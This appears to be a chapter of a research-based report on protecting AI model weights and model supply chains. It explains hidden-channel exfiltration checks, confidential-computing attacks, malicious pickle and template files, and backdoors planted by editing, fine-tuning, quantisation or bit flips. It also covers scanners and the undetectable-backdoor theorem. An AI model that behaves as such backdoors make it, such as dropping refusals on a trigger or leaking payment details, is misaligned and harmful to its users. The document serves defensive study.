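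A choice between two tokens can carry one bit of hidden data, and a free choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can carry log₂(150,000), or about 17 bits. If 2 per cent of tokens carry one bit and the rest carry none, the average is 0.02 bits per token, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the capacity of a free choice. The actual results are weaker because honest tokens sometimes receive highly suspicious scores.

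Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chats and replies of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, the check cut the amount of hidden data that could leave to under 0.5 per cent of what could leave without it. The false-positive rate was 0.01 per cent, though the paper's abstract omits the per cent sign, which makes the rate look a hundred times higher. With 1,000 GB of answers a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

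The 0.5 per cent is an upper limit for any method of hiding data, even if the intruder's accomplice outside knows the seeds, so real leaks would probably be slower. Checking also takes less computation than answering, because the server already has the complete answer and can process all its tokens in parallel, which gives three to ten times the throughput. The server needs to check only a small share of the traffic. If a service sends 500 million answers a day and 1 per cent of them carry stolen data, a random sample of one in 5,000 contains about a thousand that do.

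Even a low error rate produces many false alarms, because the classifier judges each token separately. If it wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of tokens, about one honest 500-token answer in twenty would contain a false alarm. The security team therefore has to look for patterns across many answers, users or machines instead of investigating every alarm. Rinberg and colleagues leave the rules for this to each operator.

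The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The log and the checking server must be secure, the intruder must not be able to predict which answers the server will check, and there must be no other route out. The researchers didn't establish how many open choices an intruder could create with specially written prompts. Their largest model is also far smaller than today's leading ones.

Anthropic, where one of the paper's five authors works, has since moved towards using this kind of check. Its October 2026 safety roadmap update reports a prototype that checks live traffic to confirm that answers come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one harmless error. Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives a different reason for the project, to detect attackers who secretly modify a model after training. The update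 doesn't report how much hidden data could get past the prototype.

### Weights that only approved machines can read

Another approach is to make a stolen file useless by encrypting it. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and an intruder on that machine can then read them from memory. A trusted execution environment is a protected area inside a computer that is meant to close this gap. Using one to protect data while a program works on it is called confidential computing. In a typical setup:

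1. The developer encrypts the model file and stores the key on a separate key server.
2. The machine that will run the model sets up a protected area of memory. The processor encrypts everything in this area, so that other programs, the operating system and the machine's administrators can't read it.
3. As software loads into the area, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement. If anyone has altered the software, the measurement is different.
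4. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key that is unique to the chip and that the chip's maker vouches for. The result is a remote attestation, a statement signed by hardware about what it has loaded, which a distant party can check.
5. The key server verifies the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs. If both are in order, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read.
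6. The software in the protected area decrypts the weights and starts answering prompts.

Large models run on graphics processors, so these need a protected mode and attestation as well. Nvidia has offered both since its H100 generation.

A thief who copies the file from a disk now gets unreadable bytes, and a machine with unapproved software never receives the key. But the measurement only identifies the software and can't rule out flaws in it. An intruder who uses a flaw to take over an approved program can read the decrypted weights. Whoever controls the list can also approve a malicious program, so the developer should require a second person's consent for any change to the list.

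RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of using confidential computing throughout model development as a candidate research project. By April, the company had chosen two other projects, answer checking and a prototype of a highly secured working environment.

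Researchers have shown that someone with physical access can defeat the protection. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They recorded the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same address into the same bytes, and these patterns let the team recover secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD machines. The keys included some for signing attestations, which the team used to produce convincing forgeries. They also showed how to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors. Two related attacks published a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on machines with an older type of memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50.

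Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent attacks by someone with physical access to the memory, and AMD said it planned no fix. That is a reasonable answer for a company that runs its model in its own guarded building, where the technology still stops intruders who come in over the network. The technology is less useful to a company whose model runs in a customer's building or a rented data centre abroad, where the people it distrusts may have access to the hardware.

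A thief who extracted the signing key from one genuine machine could forge attestations that make an unprotected computer elsewhere look like an approved one. The key server might then send that computer the decryption key for the weights. The developer can reduce this risk by releasing decryption keys only to individual machines that it has registered and keeps under guard.

### Giving up portability

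Developers use upload limits, answer checks and encryption to try to confine a file that would work anywhere. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, calls the knowledge in a digital neural network immortal because the weights can outlast the machine and work just as well on another. Hinton's alternative, "mortal computation", would tie the weights to a single piece of hardware, so no portable file would exist.

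Such hardware would be analogue. A chip could represent a unit's value as a voltage and a weight as a conductance, so the circuit itself would multiply and add. It could use very little energy, but no two chips would behave exactly alike. Suppose someone trains the nine-weight network on one chip until it gives 3.125 for the input (1, 2), then copies the settings to a second chip on which the last weight has 10 per cent less effect. The second chip would return 2.7. In a network with dozens of layers, such errors could make copied settings useless.

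Hinton proposed this to reduce energy use and manufacturing costs, not to prevent theft. Still, a thief would have to take the chip, and the owner would notice it was gone. Distillation would remain possible, since it needs only the model's answers. Hinton suggests using it to pass knowledge from an old chip to a new one.

The standard training method, backpropagation, needs an exact description of the calculation that produced an error, which nobody would have for a chip with unknown quirks. Hinton's paper describes a training method that works without one. He tested it on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, which are far smaller in scale than training a language model with a trillion weights. It was somewhat slower than backpropagation and not quite as good on new examples.

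Chips with a finished model wired into them are closer to practical use. In February 2026 the Canadian start-up Taalas presented one that contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Taalas says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. These chips aren't mortal in Hinton's sense, because every chip holds the same weights, and the designers and the factory need those weights in digital form to make it. A customer who receives only the chip has no file to copy, although a well-equipped laboratory might be able to read the weights from the circuits.

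Both kinds of hardware would lack some of what makes model files useful. The owner of a mortal computer couldn't back it up, so a hardware fault could destroy months of training. The maker of a fixed chip can produce another, but can't replace the weights on one it has sold. Taalas allows small add-on adjustments, but a new model needs a new chip. A mortal computer could keep learning, but its owner couldn't copy an improvement, or a fix for a dangerous fault, to other machines, so each would have to learn it separately.

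The biggest drawback of mortal computers would be that they couldn't share weights. Developers train large models on thousands of processors at once by giving many of them identical copies of the weights, letting each copy learn from different data and combining the adjustments. They then serve millions of users with further copies. Developers couldn't train or serve models this way on mortal computers. Safety testing also relies on identical copies, because a test of one copy applies to all the others. With mortal computers, testers would have to examine every machine.

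## Model files that run code when opened

People who download models face a risk because some model files contain instructions for the user's computer as well as weights. Whoever wrote the file can use those instructions to run any program that the user could run. The pickle format allows this by design, and some formats that were meant to be safer have allowed it by accident.

### How pickle rebuilds a model

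Python follows the instructions in a pickle file using a stack, a pile of values in which each new value goes on top. Suppose someone saves the three output weights of the nine-weight network as a plain list under the name "output". To restore them, Python does the following:

1. It puts an empty dictionary, a table of names and values, on the stack.
2. It puts the text "output" on top.
3. It puts an empty list on top of that.
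4. It adds the numbers 1, −0.5 and 2 to the stack.
5. It takes the three numbers off and appends them to the list.
6. It takes the list and the text off, and stores the list in the dictionary under "output".
7. It reads the instruction to stop and returns the dictionary.

None of these steps can do harm. *Never a dill moment*, by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that pickle has no instructions for conditions, loops or arithmetic. But a real model contains more than lists and dictionaries. PyTorch keeps weights in tensor objects, which need special functions to build them, so pickle has one instruction that fetches a function from any library on the computer and another that calls it. In a harmless file, the function builds a tensor. Ordinary pickle loading doesn't check which function is fetched, so the same two instructions can call one that deletes files or starts another program.

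In a harmless demonstration, Trail of Bits took a pickle file containing a short list and added a command that prints "Hello World!" When they loaded the file, Python printed the greeting and then returned the correct list. A model can therefore load and work normally even if its file has also run other code.

The added code can also attack the model itself. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, from 2024, describes a technique called Sleepy Pickle, in which the file holds an unaltered model and code that changes the model in memory as it loads. In one demonstration, the code edited a few of the weights of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, so that it told users that drinking bleach cures the flu. The code first checked the computer's time zone, so an attacker could limit the change to one region. Comparing the stored weights with the originals would not reveal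 the change, because the file never contains the altered model. A user with a reliable hash of the original file could still detect the tampering by hashing the whole file and comparing the two.

### How many files are dangerous

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL* that 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DITTO* that only 9.3 per cent of 10,023 similarly popular repositories contained pickle models, but they looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models seem to mostly use other formats, while older ones stay in use. Some of the gap may also come from the methods, since Kellas and colleagues identified pickle files by their extensions, while Qin and colleagues tested many of the doubtful files. Pickle files also appear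 alongside safer ones. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4 and Qwen 3 that included an extra pickle file just to record the training settings.

Most pickle files are harmless, and counts of "unsafe" files greatly overstate the amount of malware. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Digregorio and colleagues cite this result as evidence of the threat, and The Next Web repeated it in *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). But an issue only means that part of a file matched one of the scanner's rules, and flagged models averaged almost seven issues each.

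Many of these rules also match harmless files. For example, attackers can use Python's *getattr* function, which fetches a named part of an object, to reach dangerous functions. But the software for YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, uses the same function to rebuild ordinary models. Of 8,859 recent pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result, 2,998 were labeled "caution" and 21 were labeled "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand, most of them YOLO models, and found nothing malicious.

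Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. They loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025 and recorded what each file did to the computer. Their tool, RE-MOAT, flagged 23 files, or about one in 3,400, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left out files larger than 16 GiB and about 10,800 files that needed extra software, and didn't run the models after loading them.

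### Malicious uploads

In January 2025 ReversingLabs, a security company, reported two models on Hugging Face that contained a reverse shell, which is code that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands on it. PickleScan, Hugging Face's own scanner, had missed both. The files used an unusual kind of compression and were damaged. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, whereas Python carries out each instruction as soon as it reads it. The malicious code at the start of each file therefore ran before Python reached the damaged part and reported an error.

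Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed its scanner. The models may never have harmed anyone, because the compression also stopped PyTorch's normal loading command from opening them. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a file uploaded in March 2026 that posed as a version of the language model Qwen2 and contained a reverse shell. It worked with PyTorch's normal command. The model supposedly had 24 layers, whose weights would take up hundreds of megabytes, but the file was only 10 kB. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, though this doesn't show how many people opened it. Hugging Face's scanners had all either reported no issue or not finished, because they couldn't read the old type of archive the file used, although PyTorch could. Hugging Face removed the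 repository after the report.

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository from May 2026 whose files collected information about the computer, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

Other attackers have put malicious code in the files that accompany the weights. According to Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI*, the security firm HiddenLayer found a fake OpenAI release that did this and six more repositories with almost identical code. A safer format for the weights wouldn't have protected people who ran those files.

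### Scanners and restricted loading

A scanner examines a file without loading it, while a restricted loader opens the file but calls only functions on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues tested both kinds of defence on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle files.

| Defence | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, Protect AI's scanner | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
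| ModelTracer, which loads the file and records its actions | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

ModelScan checks files against a list of dangerous functions, so it misses attacks that use unlisted ones. PyTorch's default loader since version 2.6 permits a short list of functions and rejects everything else. This is safer, but it also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4 per cent contained at least one model that the loader would reject. The paper's abstract applies this figure to all repositories with pickle files, but the sample excluded those that also offered another format.

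Users who need a rejected model may turn the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns it off for them because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list of allowed functions.

PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It takes about 14 seconds to analyse a library's source code and work out which functions a harmless model needs, and it blocks all others. It loaded 80 per cent of the harmless models, compared with 62 per cent for PyTorch's loader. Its success varied widely, and it loaded only 15 of 51 models made with the current YOLO software. The user also has to know which library a model came from. An attacker might still find a harmful way to combine permitted functions, though the researchers knew of no such attack.

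Newer scanners try to judge what a file does with a function. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, simulates the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then asks a language model whether the result looks like ordinary loading. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the 959 harmless ones. At that rate, if one file in 3,400 is malicious, as in the RE-MOAT study, DITTO would raise about 24 false alarms for every malicious file it caught.

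In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) trained a classifier on how often each type of instruction occurs in a file. It detected all nine files from a set that other scanners had failed to read. But when they trained it on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it wrongly flagged 39 per cent of the harmless files. They report in their abstract that it scored higher than PickleBall in this test, but not that PickleScan scored higher still. PickleScan's results depend heavily on the collection: it wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the harmless files in PickleBall's, 25 per cent in one of Qin and colleagues' tests and all of them in the SafePickle collection. A scanner's accuracy on one collection is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on others.

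RE-MOAT loads the model in an isolated environment, without inspecting the file's contents, and records every request to the operating system. It then compares these requests with a short list of actions that models normally need. Loading a model from a local disk, for instance, shouldn't involve contacting a remote server. The tool detected all 31 attacks that the researchers prepared, including some that used a weakness in Keras not yet public at the time. It missed 21 of 80 files that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, but 18 of the 21 only printed a message, which RE-MOAT's developers don't count as an attack. A more serious limit is that RE-MOAT has no defence against malicious code that detects it is being monitored and stays inactive until later, though the developers knew of no model file that did this.

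### Formats that promise safety

Some developers have tried to replace pickle with formats that describe a whole model in text. Digregorio and colleagues examined two of these in their survey of loading methods: the Keras archive, whose "safe mode" is meant to block unsafe code, and Skops, which Hugging Face introduced for models made with the scikit-learn library. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a file run any code its author wanted.

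| Software | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Keras | The loader accepted an ordinary Python function in place of a layer and called it |
| Keras | A file could use Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in an older format, and Keras gave no warning |
| Skops | A file could start from a permitted object and reach Python's internal functions |
| Skops | The safety check and the loader read different fields, so the function that ran wasn't the one checked |
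| Skops | A tool for writing model cards silently switched to a pickle-based loader for some files |

The developers fixed all six flaws, but users must install the fixed versions to be protected. After the Keras version that fixed the first flaw came out, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer ones.

With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their six test attacks to see whether its scanners would catch them. By then the flaws had been public for several weeks. Hugging Face labeled three of the attacks "Unsafe", and one never got a final label because a scanner didn't finish. It labeled the other two, both in the Skops format, "Safe", although none of the scanners supported Skops. It also gave the label "Unsafe" to harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer, which can hold Python code.

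Google's security team at first declined to fix the flaw that affected older Keras files. It told the researchers that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary, and added, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." The team said it didn't speak for the Keras developers, who later fixed the flaw.

The name "safe mode" seems to influence users. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people and analysed the answers of the 53 who had shared or loaded models. With safe mode off, they rated their comfort with loading a shared Keras model at an average of 4.5 out of 10, and 44 of them worried about hidden code. With safe mode on, the average rose to 7.8 and only 8 worried. PyTorch's weights-only setting raised comfort much less, from 5.9 to 7.0, even though its list of permitted content is much stricter. About three-quarters said they would feel more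 comfortable if a model came from a hub such as Hugging Face. The researchers recruited people through social media and direct contact, so the exact figures may not hold for developers in general.

They conclude from these results that no file format can guarantee safe loading. This is literally true, because safety also depends on the program that reads the file and on any code the user gets separately. But their attacks worked on formats in which a file can specify which Python objects to build. They didn't test safetensors, which has no way to name a function and has passed independent security audits. A safetensors file could only run code through a bug in the loading program. The format still makes a large difference in practice, since almost all the malicious models researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle. The remaining danger with safetensors comes mostly from other files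 in the repository, such as Python scripts the user allows to run or an old pickle copy of the same model.

### Chat templates

The chat template, which lays out a conversation as text for the network, is also a small program, usually written in Jinja, a language with conditions and loops. A GGUF file can contain both the template and the weights. In 2024 researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a library for running such models, let templates run arbitrary code on the user's computer. Running the template in a sandbox, where it can only work with text, solves this problem.

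A template in a sandbox can still change the text a model receives. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase. Without the phrase, the network received the same text as it would from the original template. The weights were unchanged, so comparing them with the original weights would not reveal the tampering.

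In one experiment, the trigger phrase was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With the phrase in the prompt, average accuracy on factual questions across 18 open-weight models fell from 90 to 15 per cent. Without it, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports experiments with the same kind of attack on six open and three closed models.

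The attack is more dangerous when the model can take actions. Fogel and colleagues let a model with an altered template control a web browser and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the model sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On a standard set of agent tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61 and 69 per cent of cases with two models, but only 19 per cent with a third.

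The attack works only if a user downloads the altered file and later types the phrase or reaches the situation that triggers it. A user could plausibly download such a file, because model developers often publish only full-precision weights and leave the quantised GGUF versions to volunteers. However, the attack is easier to find than a change in billions of weights, since anyone can read a template and compare it with the developer's own. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 different templates. A hub could have people review all the templates, then warn users about any file whose template hasn't been approved.

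## Weights that have been altered

An attacker can change a model's behaviour by altering its weights, without adding code or touching the chat template. The loading program treats the new numbers like the old ones, so a format that can't run code, such as safetensors, gives no protection against this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts this with malware, because the altered model "has effectively learned a conditional instruction" rather than running a hostile program.

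The change can be as small as one weight. In the nine-weight network, the first hidden unit passes on zero whenever the second input is more than half the first, as it is for (1, 2). If someone changes that unit's output weight from 1 to 100, the network's output for (1, 2) is still 3.125, and the outputs for all other inputs where the unit passes on zero also stay the same. But for (4, 1) the output jumps from −3.0625 to 95.9375. Someone who tested only inputs like (1, 2) would find nothing wrong.

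### Editing one fact

In 2023 two employees of Mithril Security, a French company, changed a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. They used a published method called ROME, as Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT*. ROME treats one of the model's grids of weights as a lookup table that takes in a pattern of numbers representing a subject and returns a pattern representing what the model associates with it. It calculates the output pattern that would lead to the desired answer, then adds a correction to the grid so that the subject's pattern produces this output. The correction has a large effect on inputs that resemble the chosen subject and almost none on others.

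The altered model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, but still got other questions right. Its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits, but this test is weak evidence for that, because ToxiGen measures how well a model recognises hateful language and an edit about the moon shouldn't affect the score. Their conclusion is still plausible, because no benchmark covers every fact and an attacker can choose a fact that the benchmark leaves out.

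They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the page included a warning that this wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but no mention of the edit. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company made the experiment public.

### Training in a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers usually install one by fine-tuning. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models from six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In one version, the trigger was the word "pls", which was meant to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The training data paired harmful requests containing "pls" with helpful answers, and the same requests without "pls" with refusals. It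 also included some ordinary questions. The refusals taught the model to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present.

With the most effective trigger, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 23 per cent without it. Another backdoor, which used no special word, made the model speak negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and the 70-billion-weight model did so in every relevant answer. The altered models' average scores on general tests stayed within about 2.5 per cent of those of clean models. Some attempts failed. When the researchers tried to make two of the models respond negatively to any question containing a trigger, they succeeded only 5 and 8 per cent of the time.

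More training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. One kind, which trains the model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight, so different full-precision weights can produce the same quantised model. With the sixteen permitted values used earlier for the nine-weight network, every number between 1.75 and 2.25 rounds to 2. Changing the last weight from 2 to 2.2 raises the full-precision output for (1, 2) from 3.125 to 3.55, but the quantised output stays at 3. An attacker can therefore choose weights that make the full-precision model behave well and the quantised one behave badly.

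Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, did this for the most popular quantisation methods for GGUF files, in three stages:

1. They trained a model to misbehave.
2. They quantised it and estimated how far each weight could move without changing its quantised value.
3. They trained the full-precision model to behave well again, while keeping each weight within its range.

Quantising the result produces a model close to the misbehaving one from the first stage. In 2024 the group had attacked simpler quantisation methods, for which it could calculate the ranges exactly. The GGUF methods adjust the spacing of the permitted values to each small block of weights, so changing one weight can affect how others in its block are rounded. The researchers therefore used narrower ranges and froze the weights with the most influence on the spacing. About four-fifths of the weights could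 still be changed.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with a common 4-bit method.

| Measure | Original model | Altered, full precision | Altered, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

Someone who tested only the full-precision models would prefer the altered one, because it writes safer code than the original. A volunteer who then quantises it and shares the result may mean no harm.

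This kind of tampering is easier to find than a trigger because it affects answers to ordinary questions, so testing the quantised file would reveal it. Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising restored the original level of code security. But one of the two models needed ten times as much noise as the other, and too much noise made the models less capable.

### Behaviour that appears after fine-tuning

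An attacker can also train a model to misbehave once a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, did this by simulating the user's fine-tuning. At each step of the attacker's training, the program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on general questions and measures how much it misbehaves. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will misbehave more. Another part of the training objective keeps the original model well behaved.

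One experiment tested an altered version of Microsoft's small Phi-2 model for unwanted advertising. Before fine-tuning, the model included the advertising phrase in 0.3 per cent of its answers. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, the share rose to 65.3 per cent with a mathematics dataset, 47.2 per cent with programming examples and 43.8 per cent with medical questions. With a fourth dataset, of general questions and answers, it reached only 0.6 per cent. Training on ordinary answers to such questions may have taught the model not to advertise.

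The researchers also altered Llama-3.2-3B so that it would lose its refusal training when fine-tuned. The altered model complied with 3.1 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 55.5 to 94.7 per cent afterwards, depending on the dataset. The unaltered model complied with 11.0 to 42.7 per cent after fine-tuning. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a user who noticed the change might blame their own data.

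Fine-tuning can activate hidden behaviour even if the attacker didn't plan for the model to be fine-tuned. *All-in-One* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B designed to misbehave after other kinds of modification. Within 100 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the model misbehaved in 71 to 93 per cent of tests. Fine-tuning on programming examples mostly had no such effect.

### Flipping bits in memory

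Attackers can also alter weights after a program has loaded them into memory. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and accessing some rows rapidly can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program uses this effect to change data it has no permission to write to.

Flipping one bit can change a weight enormously. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on the GDDR6 memory of Nvidia graphics cards, in which a single flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 per cent to below 0.5 per cent.

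An owner would soon notice a model that failed so completely. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so the attacker must choose the bits carefully. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), two early attacks of this kind needed 84 and 12 bit flips in a small image-recognition network, while OneFlip, from 2025, needs only one. OneFlip enlarges a weight near the network's output, like the change from 1 to 100 in the nine-weight network. The attacker then designs an image pattern that activates the unit that feeds into that weight.

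The attacker has to run a program on hardware that shares memory with the model, and only some cells in any chip will flip. Rowhammer also tends to flip other bits by accident, which can ruin the model and expose the attack. *BridgeHammer* (2026) therefore first maps the weak cells in the target's memory chip, then designs the backdoor to use them. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and reloading the model from its file restores the correct weights.

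### What a hash can show

A user who has a trusted hash of the original file can compare it with the hash of their own copy to detect any change, even an edit to one fact. This comparison would have exposed PoisonGPT. It does not detect bits that flip in memory later, because the file on disk stays the same. It also can't directly show whether someone has tampered with a quantised copy, because quantising changes the hash anyway.

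A matching hash doesn't show that the original was clean. The attacker may be the original publisher, who can supply a correct hash for a model with a backdoor. An honest developer may unknowingly have trained on poisoned web pages. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly grows with model size.

### Backdoor scanners

Without a clean original for comparison, a defender has to look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 8 × 10²⁵ five-token triggers, which is too many to try. Scanners for image classifiers can instead take each possible answer and search for an input pattern that forces it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that a language model has far too many possible answers for that.

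Their scanner, BAIT, uses a side effect of training a model to give a fixed response. Once the model has produced the first few words of that response, it predicts the rest with unusual confidence. BAIT searches for such word sequences, so it does not need the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which describes the results of a US government research programme, gives BAIT an average score of 0.98, meaning a 98 per cent chance of ranking a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Older methods scored 0.61, and guessing would score 0.5.

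Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use the tendency of models to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. Their scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces some of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs.
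3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures the model's reaction. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the question, make the answer more predictable and change it from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner can work without finding the whole trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. The largest model had only 14 billion weights. In the same study, BAIT detected 43 to 92 per cent of the fixed-response models, depending on the model family, and failed to finish within 24 hours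 on one family.

These results come mostly from backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase or a fixed response. BAIT failed to detect the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which are triggered by the length of the prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by a meaning instead of a phrase, so a scanner has no fixed string to find. One model in that study favours left-leaning policies only if users say they work for the federal government and ask for a political opinion.

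Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves, and a real defender's list might not include it. Some models also misbehaved in response to so many random tokens that the trigger didn't stand out. Three more sophisticated search methods never found the trigger. They found other inputs that made the model misbehave, which shows that a model is unsafe but not that someone has planted a backdoor.

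Scanners can also raise false alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious", partly because any model can react oddly to rare tokens. Most scanners need the weights, so they don't work on hosted models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that needs only the model's answers and feeds each one back as the next prompt. The method found a trigger in 2.2 per cent of rounds across six backdoored models, but none in 200 rounds with Gemma-3.

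### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better scanners may close some of these gaps, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the amount. The paper proves one result for a bank that can only query the model and another for a bank that can also inspect its weights.

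The result about queries assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. The company adds a part to the network that checks whether some digits of the input form a valid digital signature for the rest and, if they do, determines the output. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so the bank can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The method works for any classifier. The construction doesn't hide the signature checker, so a bank that could read the weights might notice it.

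The other result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Newer cryptography relies on the same assumption. The main example is a classifier with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Normally, the training program draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random, never changes them, and learns only the wᵢ. The company does the rest of the training honestly but chooses the gᵢ so that, for a secret list of numbers s, every gᵢ · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. The gᵢ look random to anyone without s, so no efficient program can tell this model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser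 and colleagues prove a similar result, under a different assumption, for a network with one hidden layer that replaces negative sums with zero.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concludes that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This means that no scanner can catch every possible backdoor. The theorem concerns backdoors built to be undetectable, so it is compatible with a scanner catching 36 of 41 ordinary ones. The paper's result about backdoors that stay hidden even from someone inspecting the weights also depends on a hidden layer of random numbers that training never changes. Training a language model normally adjusts all the layers, and the paper leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive that.

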